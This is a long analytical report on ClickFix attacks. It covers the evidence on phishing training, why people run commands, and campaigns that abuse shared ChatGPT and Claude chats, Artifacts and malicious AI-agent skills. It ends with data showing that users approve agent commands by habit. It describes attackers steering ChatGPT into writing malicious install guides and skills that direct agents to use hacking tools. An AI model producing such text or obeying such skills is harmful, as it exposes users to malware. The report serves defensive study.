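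Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who failed once did not fail again, and they treat this as a sign that immediate feedback works. Chance alone could produce a similar figure. Over the whole year, 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If every employee had that same chance of failing each of ten emails and learned nothing, about 59% would never fail and 32% would fail exactly once, so 78% of those who failed at all would fail only once. The real calculation is more complicated because some employees were easier to fool than others, but the 70% figure is not evidence that the lessons worked.

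New staff accounted for about 25% of the failures when they made up less than 10% of the workforce, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. They had already taken an introductory course and had to score eight out of ten in a quiz before they could use the company's systems. Passing the quiz evidently didn't make them as careful as their colleagues, who may have done better because they had more practice with the imitation emails or because they knew what the company's real emails look like.

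Other research is less encouraging. Tóth and colleagues summarise *Phishing in organizations* (2022), in which Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months. Employees who fell for a phishing email landed on an optional training page, which was ineffective and in some cases made them more likely to fall for later emails.

McKerchar's *Phake phishing* describes two studies with thousands of participants, from 2021 and 2025, that found only a very small benefit from imitation phishing. The 2025 study also found that annual awareness training made no significant difference, and that people who failed a test tended not to engage with the lesson afterwards. The 2021 study may be an earlier version of Lain's, since the dates and findings fit, so counting it as separate evidence would be unwise. McKerchar also reports criticisms that the 2025 study covered a single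 organisation, counted only clicks and did not consider the quality of the training.

The results could be compatible, because Tóth and colleagues made the lesson compulsory, and people can't learn much from a lesson they skip. But the most encouraging result comes from a study that can't separate the lesson's effect from the effects of everything else that happened that year. There is good reason to doubt that occasional, optional training does much, but the evidence is too weak to establish that compulsory training halves the risk.

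None of these studies involved running a command, and there are reasons to expect the ClickFix rule to work better than ordinary phishing training. Phishing emails resemble real ones, and staff have to click links in real emails all day. A real CAPTCHA never sends anyone to the Run dialog, so being sent there is a clear sign of danger to anyone who knows this. The victim also has to complete several steps, which gives them time to remember the lesson. But ClickFix often reaches people through search results and hacked websites, where they may not be thinking about their workplace phishing training.

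Even a real halving of each person's risk would leave a large company exposed. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, cutting that risk from 0.5% to 0.25% lowers the chance that at least one runs the command from almost certain to about 92%. McKerchar makes the same point about phishing, where one click can be enough, and prefers to count how many people report a suspicious message and how quickly. If an early report let the company block the page after only 100 employees had seen it, the chance of an infection would fall to about 39%, even with each person's risk still at 0.5%.

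## Whether the attacks show a failure to understand commands

It is natural to conclude from ClickFix that ordinary people can't judge computer commands. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Many people have run harmful commands that attackers put in front of them.
2. These people had a fair chance to judge the commands.
3. They would have refused if they had understood them.
4. Therefore, people without technical training can't judge commands.

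There is little reason to doubt the first premise, since Microsoft describes campaigns aimed at thousands of devices every day, and there would be many victims even if only a small share of the people targeted complied. The other two premises are doubtful. The conclusion is also about people without technical training, but investigators rarely record what training the victims had.

### Whether victims had a fair chance

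People can't judge a command they don't know is there. Swiss NCSC's *Week 8*, a public warning from 2026, notes that people often don't realise that a website has copied a command, and that the keyboard shortcuts it gives them seem harmless. Someone who thinks they are finishing a CAPTCHA isn't trying to judge a command, so falling for the attack doesn't mean they misjudged it.

Even victims who knew they were running a command often couldn't have read it. In most of the documented Windows campaigns since late 2024, the functional part of the command was probably out of view, and the Mac commands in Recorded Future's study were encoded. An administrator couldn't have read those commands at a glance either, so they are a poor test of how much training helps.

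The premise is more plausible when victims type the command, because they have to look at it. *The 'vice' in tech advice* (Hassan Nejad) describes attacks disguised as technical tips on social media and elsewhere, in which people paste or type a command. But Hassan Nejad calls these commands "seemingly benign", so a victim could have read one with some care and still found nothing wrong.

Many victims therefore had no fair chance to judge the command. Some did, but nobody has measured how many.

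### Whether understanding would have made them refuse

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "understood" means. If it means knowing that the command would lead to stolen passwords, almost everyone would have refused. But a typical ClickFix command only downloads and runs a second script, so even an expert couldn't tell from reading it that passwords would be stolen. If "understood" means knowing that the command would download and run something, some victims might still have run it, because they thought they were installing a missing font or a camera update.

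An experiment on software installation shows that people sometimes notice a warning sign and continue anyway. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people to review three online games. The researchers secretly controlled the third game's website, where an imitation Windows message requested permission to install software. The message named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to pick the publisher's name from a list.

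| | Installed, genuine name | Installed, false name | Installed and failed to identify the false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 64 of 101 (63%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 44 of 87 (51%) |
| Had to retype the name first | 50 of 84 (60%) | 31 of 96 (32%) | 8 of 96 (8%) |

With the ordinary message, the false name made almost no difference, and most people who installed the software couldn't identify its publisher. Spotting the misspelling took no technical knowledge, so the main problem was probably inattention. Retyping the name cut installations of the suspicious software by about half but hardly affected installations of the genuine software.

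But 23 of the 96 people who had to retype the false name installed the software and later identified the name correctly. Some may have remembered the odd spelling without seeing it as a danger. In the pilot tests, people who recognised the errors but still installed the software often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A publisher's name is much simpler than a command, but the result gives good reason not to assume that people who understand a risk will avoid it.

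### The people who closed the page

Investigators find victims through infected computers, and they find little trace of people who close the page. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two companies paste a ClickFix command and see all of it before deciding whether to run it. In the first company, 950 people understand the command and cancel, while 50 don't understand it and press Enter. In the second, nobody understands it, but 950 cancel because they think a website shouldn't be asking for this, and the other 50 press Enter. Both companies have 50 infected computers, so the number of infections doesn't show how many people could judge the command.

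Counts of attacks, such as the ReliaQuest ranking that Palmer reported, can't separate these cases either.

Closing the page doesn't prove that someone is a good judge of commands, either. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), 12 people saw examples of fraudulent messages and calls and said whether they would respond. When the fraud relied on authority, 13% of the answers were yes. Many of those who refused said that the request had come through the wrong channel, that it looked illegitimate or that they distrusted it. One person said that a caller should have emailed the request instead.

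This study was very small and used screenshots and recordings, with nothing at stake. Still, these reasons would also protect someone from ClickFix even if they didn't read the command.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Someone might run a harmful command for at least four reasons. They may not have looked at it, they may have looked but not understood it, they may have trusted whoever seemed to be asking, or they may have acted out of habit or in a hurry to finish what they were doing.

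Several of these can be true of the same person. Trust and hurry are also reasons for not looking, so evidence that someone didn't look leaves open why they didn't. The explanations do lead to different expectations, however:

| Explanation | Experts compared with novices | Making the command readable | Interrupting the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | Little difference, unless experts look more often | Little effect | Helps if it makes them look at the command |
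| Could not read it | Experts refuse more often when the command is visible and not encoded | Large effect | A pause does little, but a plain explanation helps |
| Trusted the source | Little difference if both trust the source | Little effect unless the text contradicts the story | A pause does little, but evidence that the source is false helps |
| Habit or hurry | Little difference, or experts do worse at tasks they repeat often | Little effect | A pause helps at first, then less as people get used to it |

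No published study has tested these predictions with a ClickFix lure. The nearest evidence comes from emails, logins and software installation.

### What the evidence favours

Researchers haven't established whether experts resist ClickFix better than novices, but *Phishing in an Academic Community* found that technical students resisted phishing better than other students. With one email, 22% of engineering and information technology students clicked, compared with 49% in natural sciences and mathematics and 68% in arts, humanities and social sciences. With the more successful "Quadmania" email, the figures were 74%, 83% and 95%, so most of the technical students clicked too.

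In *Attention and past behavior, not security knowledge, modulate users’ decisions to login*, participants had to decide as quickly and accurately as possible whether it was safe to log in to a series of websites. Their knowledge of information security was not necessarily a good predictor of their decisions. Familiarity with the website affected their decisions, as did the stress of a bonus that depended on speed and accuracy. These results fit the trust and hurry explanations, although the task itself put people in a hurry.

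Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the message requested access to "all files and folders". Of the 81 people who saw the ordinary version, 41 agreed, and 34 of those 41 couldn't identify afterwards what they had allowed. In a comparison group, the message requested only permission to store a website cookie, and 47 of 82 people agreed. People therefore agreed to the file request only slightly less often, although it was far more dangerous and written in plain English.

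*What You See is Not What You Get* (2023) found that people clicked on a phishing link less often when the email displayed the link's address than when a button or ordinary words hid it. The effect was small (0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Showing people the text seems to help a little, as long as some of them look at it.

**Interruptions.** Neither Microsoft nor Apple has published how many people stop at a paste warning, but *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka et al., 2025) tested several interruptions to people handling emails. The 1,573 American participants played employees of an invented company, and each received 14 emails, three of them phishing. After clicking a link, some had to confirm that they wanted to visit the address. Others had to drag pieces of the address into place, a task they couldn't get wrong. A third group had to pick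 out, highlight or retype the domain, the part of the address that identifies the website, and saw an alert if they made a mistake.

| What happened after a click | Phishing emails that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% |
| The address appeared again, with a request to confirm | 57% |
| The participant put the address back together | 61% |
| The participant had to identify the domain | 35% |

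Showing the address again helped, so some people in the first group probably hadn't looked at it properly. Handling the address helped no more than seeing it again. People improved most when they had to commit to an answer that could be wrong.

When people highlighted or retyped the domain of a phishing link, their most common mistake was to give the domain of the company the attackers were imitating. For `paypal.com-login.com`, for example, they answered "paypal.com", although the real domain is "com-login.com". They had looked at the address and still gave the answer the email had led them to expect. Misplaced trust could explain this, but many participants also misunderstood what a domain is, since they often gave the whole address even when the link was genuine. Lain and colleagues blame inattention more than lack of education, which is fair for the misspelled addresses but less convincing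 for these mistakes.

**Habit.** In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to answer the same message as many times as they could in five minutes. One line was irrelevant at first, but later told them to choose "No". With the ordinary design, only 14% obeyed the first time that instruction appeared, and 61% never did. When people had to retype the line, 73% obeyed the first time. The participants could read the instruction, but repetition had taught them that the line didn't matter. However, the task also rewarded speed, and few people meet hundreds of CAPTCHAs in a row.

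Inattention is the explanation these studies support best, and habit and trust are its likely causes. Comprehension may still matter, because most of the texts in the studies were far easier to read than a command.

### Measuring attention and comprehension separately

Researchers measured attention and comprehension separately in an earlier dispute about phone app permissions. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as "read contact data" or "full Internet access", before installing it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Someone who installed a harmful app might have ignored the list, misunderstood it or decided the app was worth the risk.

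*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and in-person interviews with another 25. The survey asked what people had looked at before their last installation, then tested them with three permission questions chosen at random from a set. In the interviews, the researchers watched people install a coupon app on their own phones and asked what was on the page they had just passed. Later, each person explained the permissions of an app they already used.

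| What the researchers measured | Online survey | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions last time | 4 of 24 looked (17%), 10 knew of the list but didn't look, and 10 were unaware of it |
| Comprehension | 8 of 302 answered all three questions correctly (2.6%) | On average, people explained 39% of the permissions correctly |
| Refusal | 57% said they had once rejected an app because of its permissions | 5 of 25 could give details of having done so (20%) |

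The 2.6% figure understates how well people did, because a question could have several correct choices and an answer counted as correct only if it included all of them and no others. About 53% of the answers included at least one correct choice. Even so, one participant described the problem well: "I know what they mean in terms of the face value of the words."

People paid little attention to the list and understood little of it, so fixing only one of these problems would not have been enough. Most people hadn't looked at the list, so clearer wording alone would not have helped them. But survey respondents who said they had looked answered only 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for the others, so making everyone look would still have left many of them confused.

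Whether people had rejected an app was a poor guide to how well they understood permissions. Of the five interviewees who described rejecting an app, one couldn't explain any permission correctly in the test and another explained two out of seven. Three of the five people who paid attention to permissions and understood them fairly well had never rejected an app because of them. Felt and colleagues point out that these three may not have encountered a suspicious app.

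Android's makers wrote the permissions to inform people, whereas ClickFix attackers write their pages to mislead them. The percentages therefore don't apply to ClickFix, but researchers could use the same method to study it.

### Why low comprehension still matters

A defender of the original argument could reply that people pay little attention to commands because they can't understand them. An administrator who glances at a command may be alarmed to see that it downloads and runs a file. To someone who can't read commands, they all look equally strange, so a harmful one doesn't stand out. After seeing a few, that person has little reason to keep looking.

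This is a good reply, and the Android study gives it some support. Two of the interviewees had never read the permissions page because they thought it contained legal terms. People who looked at permissions also understood them better, although they may have learned about them by looking.

However, poor comprehension can't fully explain inattention, since people also ignored "all files and folders" and a misspelled "Microsoft". Unreadable text may even put some people off, as Proofpoint's analysts expected when attackers asked victims to copy an encoded command by hand. When attackers hid the command, being able to read it wouldn't have alerted victims unless they looked for it.

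The attacks support the narrower conclusion that some people will run a command without effectively checking what it does if a page gives them a believable reason. Running a command is therefore not evidence that someone read it and judged it safe. The attacks do not establish that people without technical training are unable to judge a command when they can see it, have time to read it and know they are supposed to judge it, because ClickFix rarely puts them in that position. The Android results suggest that they may well be bad at it.

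### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could adapt the fake game website. They would recruit administrators and novices to review websites, and one of the sites would ask them to paste a line into an imitation Run dialog. The dialog would be part of the web page, so the pasted line could not run as a command on the participant's computer.

Each person would receive one of two invented commands, both readable without training:

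`show-clock --now`

`send-photos --to stranger.example`

If people ran both commands equally often, they probably weren't basing their decision on the text. The researchers would then ask everyone who ran the second command what it was supposed to do, first from memory and then with the command in front of them and no time limit.

| From memory | With the line in view | Most likely reason for running it |
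|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | They did not look properly |
| Wrong | Wrong | They could not read it, though they may not have looked either |
| Right | Right | They trusted the source or accepted the risk |

Other groups would receive the photo command either encoded or with the working part pushed out of view. If they ran the command about as often as people who could read it, being able to read it would have made little difference to whether people ran it.

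To test trust, the researchers would give everyone the same request but tell some people it came from the university running the study and others that it came from an unknown advertiser. To test hurry and habit, they would offer some people a bonus for speed and give others several harmless checks to complete first. They would interrupt two more groups, one with a five-second wait and the other with a question about what the line will do. If the wait worked as well as the question, hurry would be the likelier problem. If only the question worked, people needed to think about the text.

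If 60% of one group and 45% of another ran the command, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to record who left and at what point. In the first experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 4,048 people began and 1,771 never reached the installation message. Counting those people as having refused the installation would have greatly overstated how cautious participants were.

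The experiment would have to deceive participants, because people who knew its purpose would examine every line. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and explained the deception afterwards. Fewer than 2% of participants objected to it. A ClickFix version would also give people practice in doing something dangerous, so the researchers should tell them afterwards that no genuine website check requires running a command.

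The results would probably overstate how many people would run a real command. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an earlier banking experiment in which two thirds of participants playing a role ignored every warning sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. The risk would feel more real if participants used their own computers and accounts, but researchers would then have to deceive them about a danger to their own property.

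## Commands that seem to come from an AI assistant

That experiment would vary who seems to be asking people to run the command. Since late 2025, attackers have been trying to make the request seem to come from an AI assistant, which ESET calls AI-fix. Between December 2025 and May 2026, ESET found troubleshooting pages for problems that did not exist on the real websites of AI companies. The attackers had used features that let people publish what they make with a chatbot, such as Artifacts in Anthropic's Claude, Canvas in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Pages. The instructions were typical of ClickFix attacks, but visitors were likely to think that an AI had written them, and ESET argues that people increasingly trust AI tools.

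ESET gives no separate figure for AI-fix. The 108% rise it reports covers everything it detects as "HTML/FakeCaptcha", and it is unclear how well a detection with that name would pick up a help page on Anthropic's website.

These ClickFix cases most resemble an AI agent's proposal, because the person has a task and an AI product seems to recommend a command for it. An attacker can imitate an assistant on their own website or put text on the assistant's real website. An assistant can also give bad advice with no attacker involved. Checking the web address exposes only the imitation, because the address is genuine in the other two situations.

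### Imitation websites

In November 2025, a Google advertisement offering Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, led Mac users to a copy of OpenAI's page on Google's free website service. *進化する悪意*, the Japanese edition of a study by the security company Sophos, describes the copy as indistinguishable from the real page. The download button displayed instructions to open Terminal and paste a command.

Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes a larger operation that began on 8 April 2026. The operation's advertisements led to pages on GitLab's free website service that imitated those of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other AI tools.

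In both campaigns, victims wanted to install the AI product. They did not have to believe that an assistant was advising them, so these attacks are more like the fake installation pages for programming tools than like a command proposed by an AI agent.

### A stranger's conversation with ChatGPT

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infected Mac that the company investigated on 5 December 2025. The user had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Near the top of the results were two conversations that seemed to answer the question, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, both on the chatbots' real websites. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation and ran the command it recommended, which installed an infostealer.

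An attacker had used ChatGPT's sharing feature to publish this conversation at a public address. It contained numbered steps and assurances that the command "safely removes" files without touching personal data. The attacker had encoded the command's web address in Base64, so most readers could not check these assurances against the command itself.

It is less clear how the attackers got the text into such conversations. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) examines a similar conversation, which posed as an installation guide for Atlas. According to Kaspersky, the attackers prompted ChatGPT until it produced the guide they wanted, then removed the earlier part of the exchange. Semon, a researcher at Huntress, suggested to IT Brew (2025) that attackers could instead have the website load a file from elsewhere and display it as part of the conversation. ChatGPT generates the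 words only with the first method, but the reader is in the same position either way, because an attacker chose the command.

A line above the false Atlas guide identified it as "a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". Kaspersky thinks a careful user would realise from this that the guide was just a stranger's chat. That is probably true, but the user might not see why it mattered, because a lot of good computer advice consists of strangers' published questions and the answers they received. The user would not learn from the label that the anonymous person could have controlled what ChatGPT appeared to say.

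In a second December campaign that Sophos studied, the shared ChatGPT conversations offered help with cleaning up a Mac or installing a tool, but sent readers to a page imitating GitHub for the command. That page displayed a genuine Apple domain and described the Terminal method as intended for experienced users, which Sophos regards as flattery.

Sophos queried the attackers' own counter for this campaign. Moonlock's *ClickFix scams evolve to infect Macs with infostealers* puts the total at about 30,000 people by 28 December. The counter went up when someone clicked "Copy" on the fake GitHub page, and the attackers designed it to count each internet address only once. Sophos points out that a click doesn't necessarily mean the computer was infected. It also doesn't report how many of these people came from a ChatGPT conversation, so the figure doesn't measure how persuasive the conversations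 were.

### Help pages on Claude's website

In February 2026, people who searched Google for Homebrew saw an advertisement with Claude's real web address. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* explains that the advertisement led to a public Artifact, which anyone with an account could have made. The page matched Homebrew's real installation instructions except for the command.

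AdGuard found two such pages, whose own counters showed about 25,000 visits in total. Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix* reports 15,600 views of an Artifact named "macOS Secure Command Execution". This may be one of AdGuard's pages, counted earlier, so adding the two figures could count the same visits twice. AdGuard acknowledges that nobody can tell how many visitors ran the command.

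A notice at the top of the page warned that a user had made the page. AdGuard complains that the notice was in tiny print and did not appear on phones, although its absence there matters less when the command works only on a Mac. AdGuard's stronger criticism is that Anthropic keeps users' pages at the same main address as its own, where few people can tell the two apart.

The operation Trend Micro was following moved to Claude's website on 6 May. People who searched for Claude then saw advertisements for shared Claude chats, some made to look like guides from "Apple Support". Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) described similar chats six days later.

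Trend Micro appears to be counting visits to the pages when it refers to "over 2,000 victims" of this operation. The traffic it recorded in the six phases adds up to 2,530 hits, and its percentages by country are based on the same total.

Traffic was also lower after the move. The imitation pages received 753 hits in the first six days of the operation, while the shared chats received 337 in the last 25 days. The number of visits depends on how much the attackers spend on advertisements and how quickly Google removes them, so the drop doesn't mean that people found the real website less convincing.

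| Text that people found | What they were looking for | AI company's reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats (Huntress) | Disk space | None reported |
| Shared ChatGPT chat (Kaspersky) | The Atlas browser | None reported |
| Shared ChatGPT chats that led to a false GitHub page (Sophos) | Help with cleaning up a Mac, or a new tool | None reported |
| Public Claude Artifacts (AdGuard) | Homebrew | Anthropic removed one page 16 hours after AdGuard reported it |
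| Shared Claude chats (Trend Micro) | Claude, in most cases | Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the chats and began adding protections |

Sixteen hours is a long time for a page that an attacker is advertising. The Artifact had about 10,000 visits when AdGuard began watching it and about 21,000 when Anthropic took it down, so roughly half of the visits came after AdGuard had found it. A second Artifact was still online when AdGuard published its findings.

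Trend Micro suggests that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain Terminal commands and receive visitors from paid advertisements. Either feature is innocent by itself, but few people have a good reason to advertise a chat about Terminal. According to Trend Micro, Anthropic had not said which protections it was adding. On 9 August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty crypto wallets* reported another fake guide at a real Claude sharing address, again promoted by a Google advertisement. If the attackers created that guide after June, the new protections had not stopped them.

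### When the assistant itself is wrong

None of these investigators describes an assistant giving the attackers' command in answer to an honest question. In the closest case, Kaspersky's, ChatGPT apparently generated the guide, but for someone who was trying to get exactly that text.

When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow the guide's instructions, ChatGPT answered that doing so was not safe. Victims could therefore have been warned by the product they believed they were trusting. As a general precaution, Kaspersky recommends that people who can't read a command paste it into a chatbot and ask what it does and whether it is dangerous.

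Asking a chatbot about a command is good advice for a novice faced with a line of Base64, which a chatbot can usually decode. But Kaspersky shows only one example and doesn't report how often a chatbot approves a harmful command. Like a human expert, a chatbot can't tell what a script will do before the script is downloaded, although it can warn that the command would run one. And someone who already believes ChatGPT wrote the instructions may see no point in asking it again.

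An AI assistant can also suggest a harmful command by mistake. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to free up disk space, and it suggests a command that deletes a folder containing the only copies of their photographs. Checking the source won't reveal the problem, because the website is real and the answer is meant for them. The loss can be prevented only if someone works out what the command will do and notices that the folder matters.

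People can't tell an assistant's good commands from its bad ones with a rule as simple as the one about website checks, so understanding commands matters more here than in most ClickFix attacks.

ESET describes add-ons for AI agents that are advertised as scanning for security threats but perform only very basic checks. The agent may then report with great confidence that a file is "safe", and the user has little reason to doubt it.

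### Add-ons for AI agents

These add-ons are called skills. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with program files, for doing a particular task. The instructions can cover which services the agent should use and what data it should open. People can download skills written by strangers, much as they download browser extensions.

ESET's scans of these skills grew quickly in the spring of 2026:

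| | Start of March to May 2026 | End |
|---|---|---|
| Different skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Skills blocked as malicious | About 600 | Over 3,000 |
| Malicious share | About 1% | About 0.3% |

The number of malicious skills rose at least fivefold, but the total number of skills rose about fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell. That share includes only the malicious skills ESET recognised, and it doesn't measure how many people installed them. This matters because one popular malicious skill can do more damage than many that nobody downloads.

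ESET's published examples don't include a skill that told a person to paste a command. One malicious skill offered to evaluate videos and handled the user's key for a paid Google service. Its makers could have redirected that key to themselves. Other malicious skills directed the agent to use hacking tools against a company's network. Of the skills ESET evaluated more closely, 84% ran commands that the user hadn't started, though many legitimate skills also need to do this.

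A skill's author therefore often doesn't need to persuade anyone to open Terminal. ESET warns that attackers could easily repackage AI-fix instructions for agents to carry out, so that the person would at most approve the command. Attackers could similarly use custom chatbots, which someone sets up with standing instructions and offers to others, but none of the cases above involved one.

### Whether asking for help makes people less suspicious

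Apple's paste warning lists "chat agents" among the places where people find harmful instructions. Apple says the warning is meant to stop anyone from tricking users into running a command they "didn't expect". Kaspersky similarly advises people never to follow guides they "didn't ask for" and don't fully understand.

The Mac owner in Huntress' case had gone looking for a guide and presumably wasn't surprised to find a command in it. Advice about unexpected instructions applies much better to a pop-up or a fake CAPTCHA than to a search result.

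Several security companies think that attackers benefit because people are used to copying commands when they get help or install software. Huntress points out that the victim only had to search, click, copy and paste, which is normal for someone who needs help with a Mac, and it rejects the idea that such users are careless. AdGuard notes that people who look up Homebrew expect to run a command. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Push Security makes a similar point about fake installation pages.

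The argument is convincing, since someone with a full disk has a reason to run a command before the attacker's page opens, but nobody has measured how much difference this makes. Two cases fit this argument. The user whose "certificate installation" pop-up kept returning dismissed it several times before giving in, whereas Huntress reports no hesitation by the person who found the ChatGPT conversation. But these are only two people, and investigators know about them only because both eventually ran a command. Huntress also doesn't explain how it learned what the second person believed.

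Even a reliable compliance rate for each type of lure wouldn't show whether people are less suspicious of commands they find through a search. People who search for ways to clear a disk want to solve a problem, and people who search for Homebrew are often used to Terminal. Both groups might run more commands than other visitors even if they were just as suspicious. A fair comparison would give everyone the same full disk and the same harmless command, and randomly assign them to find the command through a search or see it in a pop-up.

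The role of AI is also uncertain. Sophos suggests that people who have heard warnings about dangerous websites for years may not realize that a ChatGPT conversation could be dangerous. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*, Push Security argues that AI tools have made it normal for people to install software by command when they are too inexperienced to tell a good command from a bad one. That may be right, but the campaign it described is weak evidence, because the victims received a harmful program to download rather than a command to run.

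The attackers' choice of websites suggests that an AI's apparent advice is useful to them but not essential. By 13 February, AdGuard had found the same tactic on a page at Evernote, a note-taking service, where no reader would think that ChatGPT was advising them. According to The Hacker News, Guardio found harmful answers to common Mac problems on Medium, Squarespace and several other services. In all these attacks, a search result leads to a respectable address and seems to answer the reader's question. Without success rates for each website, it is impossible to tell how much an AI's name helps the attackers.

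In the shared-chat cases where investigators traced the victim's route, the victim had searched Google and then read an answer that a chatbot had apparently given to someone else. These cases therefore can't show how far people trust a command from an assistant they consulted themselves, as users of AI agents do. They do suggest a precaution that requires no knowledge of commands, which is to check whether you typed the question above the answer.

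## What carries over to approving an AI agent's command

That precaution won't help people who use an AI agent, because they did type the question themselves. In the AI-fix cases an attacker chose the command, while an agent normally chooses one to carry out its user's task. But in both cases, the user is shown a line of text that will run with their permissions if they agree.

### How an approval prompt works

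An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that acts on the computer for it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how the two work together after the user has set a task:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a command.
2. The program checks its settings. It may run the command immediately, block it, or show it to the user in an approval prompt.
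3. The user allows or refuses the command. Some prompts also offer to stop asking about similar commands.
4. If the user allows it, the program runs the command.
5. The program passes the result back to the model, which proposes the next action.

A long task can take hundreds of these rounds. If someone asks an agent to organise their recipes, the first prompt might show `mkdir Soups`, and a beginner could probably guess that this makes a folder. Other commands reveal much less. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever instructions are in the file setup.py. Even an expert can't tell from the prompt alone what those instructions are.

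Most approval prompts in working products show the bare command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Products differ more in when they ask for approval. In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and terminal command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Since 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans have normally started in "auto mode", in which a separate AI check blocks risky actions and lets the rest run without asking.

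For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four used approval prompts at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controlled a remote browser and gave the researchers no way to allow or refuse its actions there.

### How the two situations compare

| | ClickFix | Approval prompt | The agent case is |
|---|---|---|---|
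| Who starts the exchange | The attacker, with a lure | The user, with a task | Safer |
| Who explains the command | The attacker, falsely | The agent, usually honestly but sometimes wrongly | Safer |
| What is visible | Often only a false ID or encoded text | Usually the command, but seldom its effects | Safer |
| How much effort running it takes | Opening a box, pasting and pressing Enter | One click or key press | Riskier |
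| How often the person must decide | Rarely | Up to hundreds of times a day | Riskier |
| How often the command is harmful | Always | Rarely | Safer for each command |
| Whom the person trusts | A website or company that the attacker imitates | A product the person chose | Unknown |

The odd steps in a ClickFix attack can make a victim suspicious. An agent's user gets no such signal, because agents normally work by running commands. Agent users also see approval prompts far more often than anyone sees paste warnings.

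Harmful commands are rare, which is good for the user overall but makes each one harder to catch. A person who has approved 500 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Trust is harder to assess. A user's trust in an agent may rest on months of good results, so it is better founded than a victim's trust in a fake Cloudflare page, but it may also stop the user from checking the agent's commands. Of the four explanations for why people run harmful commands, habit therefore seems likely to matter more with agents than with ClickFix, and deception about the source seems likely to matter less.

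### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Neither article explains the difference. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made better proposals, or the mix of prompts may have changed.

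Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people click without reviewing, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This contrast shows that people do push back on an agent. But the two rates would differ even if people read everything, since someone can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, while they would rarely have a reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

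The 97% figure also covers only the prompts people still see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a terminal command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Some of these users supervise the agent by interrupting it while it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures showing that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users apparently check less beforehand and step in more often during the work. This can work well when the agent writes a bad program, which can still be fixed, but it is too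 late if the agent has already deleted a folder.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 people who work in software about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or connecting to outside services. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. These developers can read commands and are willing to work carefully, but they don't always take the same care when an agent asks for approval.

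Knowing the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more prompts.

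This evidence is all self-reported, and skipping a close review is sometimes reasonable. For example, a developer takes little risk by approving internet access for an agent on a spare computer without checking closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) used records of what people did, although for code instead of commands. It compared the earlier and later decisions of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Either growing habit or improving code could explain these changes.

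### Why the approval rate reveals so little

In this invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 commands, 10 of which are harmful. The user catches half of the harmful ones and refuses 2% of the harmless ones.

The user stops five harmful commands, and the other five run. There are 9,990 harmless commands, so the user also makes about 200 mistaken refusals. Here is how this person compares with two extreme reviewers:

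| Invented reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything without looking | 100% | 10 |
| Catches half the harmful commands and refuses 2% of the others | 98% | 5 |
| Never makes a mistake | 99.9% | 0 |

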